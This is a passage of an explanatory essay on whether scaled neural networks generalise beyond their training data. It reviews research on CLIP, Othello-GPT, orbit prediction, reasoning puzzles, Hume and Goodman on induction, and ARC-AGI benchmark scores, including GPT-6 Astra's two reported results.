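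A year later some of the same researchers found that the experiment had removed sketches resembling the test sketches but left many other drawings in the collection. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) estimated that at least 6.4 per cent of the remaining pictures, around 11 million, were drawings, paintings or other renditions. The researchers labelled 19,000 pictures by hand, trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions, and assembled 57 million pictures that were almost all photographs. They trained CLIP on these and on other collections of the same size, and tested it on sets from which they had also removed pictures of the wrong kind.

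| 57 million training pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on renditions when its training data contained none. Increasing the number of training photographs from 4 million to 57 million did not close the gap, and the photograph-only model stayed at around 40 per cent of the ordinary model's accuracy on most of the rendition tests.

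There was still some transfer, since 17.8 per cent is far better than guessing among hundreds of categories. Models trained on more photographs also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, although the extra photographs did not remove the need for renditions. The researchers saw no reason why larger collections would give a different result, but they did not test any larger than 57 million pictures, which is a small training set by current standards.

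The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In the 2023 experiment, CLIP could still learn what dogs look like from photographs and what sketches look like from drawings of cats, and then combine the two. In the 2024 experiment, it had almost no drawings to learn from. This difference may explain the results, though the 2023 team raised that explanation only as an open question. If it is right, broad data helps a network much more with new combinations of familiar things than with things missing from the data altogether.

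### The price of rare cases

Coverage also takes a lot of data. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts, mostly kinds of object, appeared in five collections of training pictures. They compared the counts with the performance of 34 models that recognise or generate pictures. Performance on a concept rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of examples. Altman's formula for intelligence and resources has the same form, but here it applies to each concept separately. If ten times as many pictures of some rare bird add ten points, adding twenty takes a hundred times as many. The trend survived when the team removed the 50 million training pictures most similar to the tests, and it also appeared in a collection made entirely of synthetic pictures and captions. The team compared different concepts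 and did not vary the number of examples of each one, so rare concepts might also be harder for other reasons.

Most concepts were rare, and much the same ones were rare in all five collections, so merging the collections would do little to fill the gaps. Suppose a particular bird appears 100 times in a collection of 400 million pictures. Reaching 10,000 examples by gathering more of the same web would take 40 billion pictures in total, while searching for the bird directly would take only 9,900 more pictures. For rare conditions, then, choosing the data well matters far more than having more of it. The team also built a test from rare concepts, and models did markedly worse on it, including some trained on companies' private collections.

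Language models can also be sensitive to how a familiar problem is presented. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), a review of general-purpose models, cites an experiment in which describing the same network of connections in different words changed accuracy by 4.8 to 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task.

### When the world changes after training

Collecting data more widely can in principle cover every hospital that exists today, but it can't show how doctors will diagnose and treat patients in five years' time. During the COVID-19 pandemic, developers built hundreds of diagnostic tools, few of which proved reliable outside the data they were developed on. *Epistemic Compression* (Lukas, 2026) recounts that some had learned to rely on hospital tags, or on the word "portable" printed on an X-ray. X-rays from more hospitals would have made those shortcuts less useful.

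Lukas, a researcher at the Charité hospital in Berlin, used old records to test how well models hold up over time, so his results do not come from systems in actual use. He measured the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On 68,546 intensive care stays between 2008 and 2019, a neural network scored 0.954 in training and 0.760 in the latest period. A simple formula based on measurements that experts had chosen went from 0.733 to 0.739, dipping to 0.716 in between.

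On loans from the lending company LendingClub, the most complex model's score fell by 0.039 as the economy changed. The score of a simpler method based on decision trees fell by 0.020, and that of a formula with eight factors rose by 0.020. The score compares borrowers who defaulted with those who repaid.

Lukas concludes that complexity backfires when the rules change, and he judges the steadier model to be the better one. For the intensive-care patients, however, performance after the change matters more than steadiness, and the neural network's worst score then was 0.740, slightly better than the formula's best. Some of the network's decline may also have been ordinary overfitting to the training records, which would have shown up even in an unchanging hospital. The comparison does show that the score in training was a very misleading guide to later performance. Lukas also compared simple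 and complex models across 15 fields, and his rule for when simple models should win agreed with the evidence in 13. However, he acknowledges that his selection left out fields where complex models clearly win, such as language modelling.

His argument about time is stronger than his ranking of models. If data stay useful for a period τ and arrive at a rate r, the amount of useful data can never be much more than

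N = τ · r.

Lukas estimates that intensive care data remains useful for about three years and that 7,000 stays are recorded each year, which gives 21,000 usable stays. For fraud, where criminals adapt to the detector, the useful life can be less than a year. Older records add examples, but of conditions that no longer hold. The formula therefore implies that a company cannot solve the problem by waiting for more data to accumulate. It does not show that 21,000 stays are too few, and Lukas admits that at face value they are enough for a simple model.

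Frequent retraining shortens the delay, but it needs outcomes from the new conditions, and these may arrive only after the model has made serious mistakes. Another answer is to give the network more information. Suppose the taxi firm adds a list of closed roads to each ride's record and collects rides from a hundred cities, some of which have closed bridges before. The input then includes the closure, and the relation between input and outcome may be unchanged. In that case, the concept shift has become a covariate shift, which broad data can reduce. Large language models are well suited to this approach because a user can describe the new situation in the prompt. Amodei told Patel that trained models are very good at learning from a long prompt of this kind.

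This is where scale helps most with distribution shift. It works if the input shows that something has changed and the training data contain either similar changes or the parts from which the network can infer what follows.

If nothing in the input reveals the change, a larger network does not help. Suppose the network receives the same input before and after the bridge closes, but the right answer changes from "on time" to "late". If it predicts "late" with probability p, its chance of error is p before the closure and 1 − p after it. These add up to 1 for any p, so no amount of training can make both small. Until someone adds the closure to its input, or late rides begin to appear in its data, the network will keep predicting that customers will arrive on time.

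## Whether language models learn rules or surface patterns

A network that had learned why rides run late, and not just which rides usually do, would need few examples of closed bridges. Whether networks learn rules is therefore very important to the argument about distribution shift. Ordinary test scores can't settle the question, because a rule and a good collection of surface patterns give the same answers in familiar cases. Experimenters look for cases where the answers differ, or look inside the network for the quantities the rule uses.

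### Games, ciphers and school sums

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The lists gave only the squares played, in order, with nothing about the board or the rules, yet the network learned to predict legal moves almost without error. It did nearly as well in games that began with a first move the team had left out of the training data. The team then used a probe, a small separate model trained to read a given fact from the numbers inside a network, and recovered the colour of the disc on each square. When they changed those numbers to flip one disc in the network's record of the board, the predicted moves changed to match, which showed that the network was using that record to predict moves.

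Models trained on ordinary text looked less impressive. In "Embers of Autoregression" (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The rule is the same whatever the message, but GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages that were likely sentences and only 13 per cent of unlikely ones. In "GSM-Symbolic" (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 problems from a popular school mathematics benchmark into templates and changed the names and numbers. This lowered most models' scores, in some cases only slightly. Adding an irrelevant clause lowered scores far more. If a problem mentioned that five of the kiwis somebody had picked were smaller than average, many models subtracted five.

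Later in 2024 OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model (one that writes out long working before it answers), did better on both tests. It decoded 92 per cent of the likely messages and 47 per cent of the unlikely ones. Adding irrelevant clauses lowered its preview version's score by 17.5 percentage points, compared with more than 65 for the worst-affected model. These gaps show that o1 was not simply applying the rule, but it could not have decoded nearly half of the unlikely messages without some grasp of it.

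### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse around the sun. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force,

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Both accounts predict where a planet will be next month, but Newton's also covers falling apples and rockets. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained only to predict orbits would arrive at anything like Newton's law.

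They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, about 20 billion tokens. It predicted orbits in new solar systems very accurately. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a forecast that repeated the planet's last position.

The team then trained the network a little further on a small sample of true forces and had it predict the rest. If it had learned something like Newton's law, a small sample should have been enough, but its predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas that fit data found that, for one sample of solar systems, the predicted force varied as cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), which does not include distance. It found a different nonsensical law for each of the five samples. The program found the correct law all five times from the predictions of a very simple learning method that received the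 true masses, positions and velocities, so the sample of forces did not cause the network's failure.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test, covering only five solar systems, on three large language models: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet and the true force at ten of them, without mentioning that these numbers were forces. Within one orbit the masses don't change, so the force times the square of the distance is constant. In the published example, the planet is 26.99 units from the sun when the force is 2.91 × 10⁻⁵, which gives a product of about 0.0212. Dividing that by the square of any other distance gives the missing force. Most of the models' answers were still poor. All three could presumably have stated Newton's law if asked, so the test measured whether they would apply it without being told that the numbers were forces.

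Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argued in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit network failed because of how its coordinates were encoded. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, initially represented by random numbers. To the untrained network, bin 3,000 was no closer to bin 3,001 than to bin 6,000. The network had to learn the layout of space from examples, and a probe showed that it had learned it only roughly. Without accurate distances, it could hardly compute a force. More data helped, but in Liu's small-scale experiments, ten times as many bins required about 14 times as much data to learn an equally good map of space.

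Liu and colleagues therefore gave their network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that small errors would not make its later predictions much less accurate. The predictions improved, but Newton's law did not appear until the team also limited how much of the orbit the network received. In this table, 1 means a probe could read the quantity perfectly from inside the network.

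| Earlier positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse, but they are enough for Newton's method. If r(t) is the planet's position at time t and a is the acceleration that the force causes, then for a short interval Δt,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a · Δt².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. A network given only two positions has to work out a.

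This shows that such networks can represent Newton's law. It gives less support to the claim that models learn rules, because the researchers chose two positions knowing that Newton's law needs exactly two. The network that received 100 positions made better long-range predictions by using Kepler's ellipse, so training for accuracy alone would favour the ellipse over Newton's law. Liu's problem was also easier, with a single planet and a sun of fixed mass. A probe shows that a network contains a quantity, whereas Vafa tested whether the network could use that quantity in a new task.

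The ellipse is a rule, though, and hardly a surface pattern. It describes the orbit of any planet alone with its sun, but fails if another star passes close by. Whether a network has learned what Altman calls "the rules" of its data depends on how far beyond the data one expects those rules to hold.

### Between a table and an algorithm

Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello. They trained a network to predict moves in games, then trained it further to report the whole board. The reported board was often wrong, but its legal moves often matched those on the true board. The network had recovered "enough of" the board to predict moves. Learning to predict moves also helped with another task. When trained further to say which colour had more discs, a network that had first learned to predict moves was right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for one that started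 from scratch.

Arithmetic is a better test of Branwen's argument, since he had predicted that enough varied sums would lead a network from memorising answers to doing addition. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a tiny network that had learned clock arithmetic, in which the numbers start again after reaching a maximum. The network first memorised its training examples and later learned an algorithm that represents numbers as angles and adds them using sines and cosines. So the change Branwen described does happen in a network trained only on this task.

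In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues looked for the same thing in large language models and found that the models combined many small rules of thumb, rather than using an algorithm or a memorised table. Each rule responds to some pattern in the numbers, such as a range in which the answer must lie, and together the rules usually produced the right answer. Vafa and colleagues cite this work, and a similar finding about Othello, to support their view that networks collect heuristics. A large enough collection can be accurate on all ordinary sums, but unlike the procedure for carrying digits, it isn't guaranteed to work on longer ones.

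### New combinations of familiar steps

A chain of thought is the working that a language model writes before its answer. If the working follows rules, a model that has learned two steps should be able to combine them in a new way. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested this on small models they trained from scratch, so they knew exactly what the training data contained.

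Each problem consisted of a short string of letters and two instructions. Each instruction either moved every letter 13 places along the alphabet or moved the first letter to the end. The models trained on three of the four possible ordered pairs of instructions. They solved every test problem that used one of those pairs, but only 0.01 per cent of those that used the fourth.

Zhao and colleagues found that when a pair of instructions was missing from training, the models followed the most similar chain from training. Suppose the missing pair is the alphabet instruction twice, which turns ABCD into NOPQ and then back into ABCD. Such a model writes the correct working, NOPQ, but then moves the first letter to the end and gives the wrong answer, OPQN. In another experiment, the models were trained on the two instructions in one order and tested on them in the reverse order. Every answer was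 right, because the order doesn't affect the final string, but all the working was wrong. Models trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four.

The study also offers a theorem. If B is the largest possible loss and Δ measures the difference between training and test distributions on a scale from 0 to 1, then, apart from a sampling error,

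test loss ≤ training loss + 2B · Δ.

If every test problem uses a pair of instructions missing from the training data, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, twice the largest possible loss. The theorem is therefore consistent with the models' failure but does not predict it. The limit is also the same whether the test problems combine familiar steps in a new way or use steps that never appeared in training.

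A more serious objection is that training on three pairs of instructions does little to make a network learn how to combine instructions in general, because storing three procedures is simpler. A person would manage the fourth pair easily, but only after years of following other instructions. Zhao and colleagues answer that models ranging from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters all behaved alike. They add that two larger models already trained on ordinary text, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (14 billion), showed similar trends after further training on the puzzles.

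This is good evidence that a larger model alone does not solve the problem. But the experiments kept the variety of instructions small, whereas companies that scale up also add variety, which Amodei thinks produces generalisation. The models in Zhao's own experiments also needed very few examples to learn the new pair, which they picked up quickly once about 1.5 in every 10,000 training problems used it. Zhao and colleagues take this as confirmation that the models depend on having seen the pattern, but it could equally mean that the models had already learned most of what they needed.

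### Long puzzles

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs of different sizes from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. The player may move only one disc at a time and may never place a larger disc on a smaller one. The rule for solving it is short. The player moves every disc except the largest to the spare peg, moves the largest disc, then moves the others on top of it. With N discs this takes 2^N − 1 moves, or 31 for five discs, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

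*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models of early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. The models solved the small versions, but their accuracy fell to almost zero as the puzzles grew, at around eight discs in the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point they also began to write shorter reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. When the prompt included the solution procedure, the models still failed at about the same size. This result is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that models learn rules, because they no longer had to discover the rule.

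*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the language model Claude Opus, raised two objections to the design. The first was that long lists of moves might exceed the models' output limits. However, at ten tokens per move, eight discs need about 2,550 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. Lawsen acknowledged that the failures came too early for output limits to explain them and suggested that the models were choosing to stop, as some had said in their answers. But Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight discs the first wrong move typically came around move 40, and a choice to stop would not explain a wrong move. A separate rerun of the experiment, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), had no truncated answers and also concluded that output limits were not the main cause.

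Lawsen's other objection, that the study had counted unsolvable cases of River Crossing as failures, was correct. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases from a revised version, noting that the models mostly failed with only three pairs, which takes 11 crossings.

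*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model still failed the Tower of Hanoi at about eight discs, even when it had to produce only a few moves at a time. In River Crossing, it had little trouble with a boat for two, where the earlier models had failed, and it solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That puzzle takes 197 crossings but is easy, because two pairs can cross and one can return, over and over. Puzzles with four or five pairs and a boat for three were much harder. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) adds two other factors, the number of possible moves at each step and how local their effects are.

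A model might also have learned the rule and still make slips. If each move has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect solution with five discs, which takes 31 moves, is 0.99^31, or 73 per cent. For eight discs it is 8 per cent, and for ten it is practically zero. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this idea with ten discs whose labels were shuffled, so that a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy collapsed again as the number of moves grew, as it would if small random errors were building up.

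Shojaee and colleagues had anticipated part of this explanation. They ran DeepSeek-R1 so that it always chose the most probable next token, and it still failed at eight discs. This rules out random token choice as the cause, but a model can make small mistakes without any randomness. They also found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs but went wrong before the fiftieth with twelve. This is harder to explain, because with a constant error rate the first mistake would come at about the same move whatever the number of discs.

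Lawsen offered evidence that the models knew the rule. When asked for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 discs, several models wrote a correct one almost every time, although Lawsen acknowledged running too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one may only require memory. They also repeated the experiment of giving models the procedure, this time using a less familiar puzzle in which red and blue checkers swap sides, and the procedure helped no more than before.

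These models could state a rule but could not apply it several hundred times in a row, which is a different ability. People who know long multiplication also make mistakes with twenty-digit numbers, and use paper or a calculator. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) gave networks of a different design an external memory and trained them on small problems. They could then handle 1,000 steps on a task that involved working through a network of logical steps, but they improved much less on the Tower of Hanoi.

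All the named models in these puzzle tests date from 2025. The best models have since improved a good deal on Epoch's index, so eight discs may no longer be the limit.

### What counts as outside the training data

Zhao and colleagues could say exactly which problems were new to their small models. Nobody outside the leading companies can do this for the large ones, because the companies don't publish their training data. Publishing it would not settle the matter, because people could still disagree about what counts as new. The sum 36,482 + 57,119 may well appear nowhere in the training text, but millions of other sums do. If a question is new whenever the data contain no exact copy of it, almost every conversation is new and language models generalise constantly. If it is new only when the data contain nothing of the same kind, hardly any question people ask is new.

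Any definition in between needs a measure of similarity, and the conclusion can depend on which measure is used. This problem arose in the tests of CLIP on sketches, although people could sort photographs from drawings by eye. There is no equally obvious way to sort text by the kind of reasoning it contains.

A critic can easily explain away a model's success by pointing to similar examples in the training data, and a defender can explain away a failure by pointing to their absence. Shojaee and colleagues, for example, suggest that the models they tested did worse at River Crossing than at the Tower of Hanoi because large River Crossing puzzles are rarer on the web. They may be right, but they inferred the shortage partly from the failure it is supposed to explain.

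Old test questions are a more practical problem, since they often end up in the training data. Shojaee and colleagues compared results on two editions of the AIME, an American school mathematics contest. People scored higher in 2025 than in 2024, which suggests that the later questions were no harder, but the models scored lower. The team suspects the models had trained on the 2024 questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and people checked, notes evidence of such contamination across widely used sets of tests.

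Researchers can keep exact copies of test questions out of a model's training data by writing the questions after training ends, generating them at random or, as with Othello-GPT, holding back part of the data. Using unsolved problems in mathematics also rules out copied answers, because no existing text contains a solution. With any of these methods, the training data may still contain a similar question or solution.

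Comparing two versions of the same problem avoids much of this difficulty. McCoy's team found that GPT-4 decoded likely sentences four times as often as unlikely ones written in the same cipher, and they could show this without knowing what was in its training data. Mirzadeh's test, which adds irrelevant clauses to problems, works the same way. If a change that is irrelevant to the rule alters the model's answer, the model was not relying on the rule alone, whatever text it had trained on.

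## Whether a system trained on the past can solve new problems

Even a network that has learned the right rule for its data may face a problem nobody had solved when the data were collected. Critics often argue, in three steps, that it must fail at such a problem because it has learned only from the past.

1. The system learns only from past examples.
2. Past examples do not settle what is right in new cases.
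3. Therefore nobody can rely on the system in new cases.

The trouble with this argument is that people learn from the past too.

### Hume's bread and Goodman's emeralds

David Hume explained in 1748, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, why past examples do not settle new cases. Bread has always nourished people, but it does not follow logically that the next loaf will. Pointing out that nature has been regular so far does not help, because that assumes the future will be like the past, which is what is in doubt. The taxi firm had the same problem, since the rules that fitted its records were evenly divided on every combination of facts it had not yet recorded.

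Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that anyone who assumes nature is regular must also say in which respects. He invented the word "grue" as an example. An object is grue if somebody examines it before a certain date, say 1 January 2030, and it is green, or if nobody examines it before that date and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two claims predict different colours for an emerald dug up in 2031.

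Goodman rejected the objection that "grue" is artificial because its definition mentions a date. He argued that whether a definition needs a date depends on the language one starts from. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before 2030 and otherwise green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as grue if examined before 2030 and otherwise bleen. Goodman's solution was that people prefer "green" because they have used it in many successful predictions. This preference is a habit, called an inductive bias in machine learning, and a network trained on human text presumably picks it up.

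So past examples don't determine the right answer in a new case for any learner, human or machine. If the critics' argument were sound as it stands, nobody could rely on a doctor to treat a new patient either. The critics need the further premise that people have something networks lack that helps them in new cases.

### What people may have and networks lack

One candidate is knowledge of causes. Suppose half of the taxi firm's rides run late, and customers ring the driver on exactly those rides. The calls may distract the drivers and make them late, or traffic may delay the rides and the customers may ring because they are tired of waiting. The records look the same either way. If the firm bans calls, though, the delays will stop if the calls cause them, and half the rides will still be late if traffic does. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where "do" marks something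 a person brings about,

P(late | no call) = 0, but P(late | do(no call)) = 0 or 0.5.

In *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, Thomas (2025) uses this result to argue against scaling. A method that uses only the records would have to give two different answers to the same input, so neither more data of that kind nor a larger network can help.

But a person who saw only the records would have the same problem. People find out about causes by intervening, or by assuming something the records don't contain. A language model's training data also include what people have written about their experiments, not just records of what happened without intervention. If other firms have banned calls and published the results, the model can learn from them what a ban does.

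Thomas also objects that training only moves a network's parameters within a fixed family of possible models, while people can invent new kinds of hypothesis. The family is fixed, but that may not restrict the network much. An ordinary computer has fixed circuits too, and it can run any program that fits in its memory.

Built-in assumptions are another possible explanation. Psychologists such as Elizabeth Spelke have found that young infants seem to expect objects to hold together and to keep existing when out of sight. Such assumptions rule out many strange hypotheses before learning begins. Networks also have assumptions, including a preference for simple functions that helps them with ordinary data. The difference is therefore in which assumptions a learner starts with. Better ones might make networks learn faster, but that possibility does not prove that networks cannot cope with anything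 new.

The most promising candidate is active testing. In 1903 Samuel Langley, the secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', but his aircraft fell into the Potomac. In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, Mukunda (2026) blames the failure on a design that had worked in small model aircraft but not at full size. The Wrights tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel.

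An experimenter chooses a wind-tunnel test to distinguish between rival hypotheses, though Hume would count it as one more past example. If 1,000 rules fit the records and each test eliminates half of those that remain, ten tests are enough to find the right one, whereas another million ordinary records may never include a case that decides between them. The taxi firm could learn more about phone calls by banning them for a day than by studying all its old rides.

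Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, treat continuous learning as a basic difference between people and machines. People learn continuously by acting and getting feedback, while a language model's parameters are frozen by the time anyone uses it. They are right about the parameters, but a model that can act may run a test, receive the result as part of its input and use it for the rest of the session. The discovery is lost when the session ends unless something has saved it. Experiments are needed to find out whether such temporary learning works well in an unfamiliar setting.

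### Skill that money can buy

Any experiment on whether a system can solve new problems has to address an argument in "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019) by François Chollet, then a researcher at Google. Chollet argued that a high score at a fixed task reveals little about a system's intelligence, because developers can write their own knowledge of the task into the system or train it on so many examples that almost nothing in the test is new. With unlimited data, they can reach any level of skill at the task. In the extreme case, the system is a table that lists the right answer for every possible input.

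Chollet accepted the fitting claim, then, and used it against the leaders who cite high scores as evidence of intelligence. He proposed to measure how efficiently a system turns what it has been given into skill at tasks for which it was not prepared. Much simplified, his measure is

intelligence ≈ (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience),

averaged over many tasks. If two pupils both score 90 per cent on an exam, one after ten practice papers and the other after ten thousand, the first has shown much more intelligence in this sense.

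A company might reply that it sells skill and doesn't care how the skill was acquired. That is a fair reply for tasks the company can prepare for, but not for a task nobody foresaw, because the company could not have acquired the skill in advance.

### Whether networks only interpolate

Some critics, including Chollet, argue that a network only interpolates, meaning that it fills in the space between its training examples, and that a truly new problem lies outside that space. Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun replied in "Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation" (2021). LeCun also criticises the belief in scale, but he thought this objection was wrong.

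The three defined interpolation precisely. A new case x lies among the training examples x₁, …, x_N if it is a weighted average of them:

x = Σ wᵢ · xᵢ, where no weight wᵢ is negative and the weights add up to 1.

If each ride is described by its distance alone, nearly every new ride passes this test, because it only has to fall between the shortest and longest rides on record. When each case is described by many numbers, almost no new case passes. If points are spread evenly through a ball of d dimensions and d is large, a new point is likely to lie among the old ones only when there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d old points. That is about 11 trillion examples for d = 100, and about 10¹¹⁵ for a grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels (d = 784). The researchers found that new pictures in standard test collections almost never lay among the training pictures, although networks classified them well.

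The taxi firm's thirty yes-or-no facts give an even simpler case. If each yes is written as 1 and each no as 0, an average of several rides has a 1 in some position only if all of those rides have a 1 there, and the same goes for 0. So a combination of facts can be an average only of rides that all have that same combination. Even if the firm had recorded every combination but one, the missing one would count as extrapolation.

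This refutes the claim that networks only interpolate, if "interpolate" has its precise meaning. But the example of the thirty facts also shows that a case can be outside the training examples in this sense and still be very easy. Critics usually mean something looser. Natural pictures occupy a thin, curved region of the space of all possible pixel arrangements, and critics think a network moves along that region between its training examples. This may be true of pictures, but nobody has explained how to tell whether a mathematical proof lies between earlier proofs, so the looser claim is very hard to test. Chollet made a more useful contribution by building a test from problems that nobody had seen before.

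### Puzzles designed to be new

Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, with his 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling every enclosed shape, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule. The puzzles rely on ideas such as objects and symmetry, which people understand without schooling, and the official test puzzles are private.

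The winning entry in a 2020 public contest solved about 20 per cent of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, reports that language models without extra reasoning when answering still did poorly in March 2026, after years of growth in pretraining. Progress came from systems that adapt or reason while they work on a puzzle. OpenAI's o3 reached 75.7 per cent in December 2024, and 87.5 per cent with far more compute.

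The foundation replaced the puzzles twice as scores rose. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept the grids but combined several rules in each puzzle, so people needed about 300 seconds instead of 30. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions. The table's figures for people are averages over individuals.

| Test | Early AI score | Later AI score | People |
|---|---|---|---|
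| ARC-AGI-1 | about 20% (2020 contest) | 97.5% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) | 64% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | about 4% (o3, early 2025) | 84.6% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | about 48% |

The human averages and the AI scores come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences between them mean nothing. The foundation often states that people can solve 100 per cent of ARC-AGI-3, meaning that at least two of about ten testers finished each game. The lower figure of 48 per cent is an estimate of the average tester's score on the public games, from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

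### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

An ARC-AGI-3 game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has a handful of possible actions and must discover what they do, what counts as winning and how to win. This is active testing in a very pure form. The score for each level depends on the number of actions:

score = (actions by a typical successful person / actions by the AI)²,

with a small bonus for beating the person. An AI that takes twice as many actions scores 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 per cent. Trying everything is therefore a poor strategy.

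ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model, both on private games. The model scored 62.7 per cent in the Standard set-up, where it carries forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9 per cent in the Provider Adapter set-up, where software designed by OpenAI also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it grows too long.

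The gap comes mostly from memory. OpenAI had complained in July that the test software discarded a model's reasoning after every action and later dropped its oldest moves, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games. For Astra, memory mattered more than long reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored with maximum effort in the Standard set-up.

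That headline goes too far, because GPT-5.6 Sol had the same kind of help and reached only 38.3 per cent, on games that were easier than the private ones. The Next Web is right that many people compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard set-up. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7 per cent and Sol's 7.8 per cent, which is still a very large improvement.

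Astra's score in the Standard set-up is better for comparing models, because that set-up treats every company's model alike. For comparison with people, its score of 99.9 per cent seems more appropriate, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. The adapter also contains no hints about the games. In the foundation's own experiments, a program with such hints, which researchers had developed on three public games, raised Claude Opus 4.6 from zero to 97.1 per cent on a version of another game but left it at zero on a further one.

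### Whether practice spoils the test

If a company can generate millions of similar puzzles, a private puzzle may be new only in its details. The foundation believes that this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, by accident or on purpose. A model can repeatedly invent puzzles of the same kind, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked. While reasoning about one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 called the number 3 green and 6 magenta. ARC puzzles use these colours, but the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor ARC, so the model's training data must have included the format. The best entry in the 2025 contest on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24 per cent with only 4 billion parameters, helped by artificial training puzzles.

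Under Chollet's measure, such practice counts as experience, so a given score indicates less intelligence. As of December 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize (2025) had verified on ARC-AGI-2 scored 37.6 per cent. Two months later, Google announced a score of 84.6 per cent. Without the companies' training data, outsiders cannot tell how much of such a rise comes from general improvement and how much from practice.

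For ARC-AGI-3 the foundation took more care. It made the private games deliberately unlike the public ones, and it used a practical test of novelty. Let ℓ(A) and ℓ(B) be the lengths of programs that solve games A and B, and ℓ(A, B) the length of a single program that solves both. The games are probably too similar if

ℓ(A, B) ≤ ½ · (ℓ(A) + ℓ(B)).

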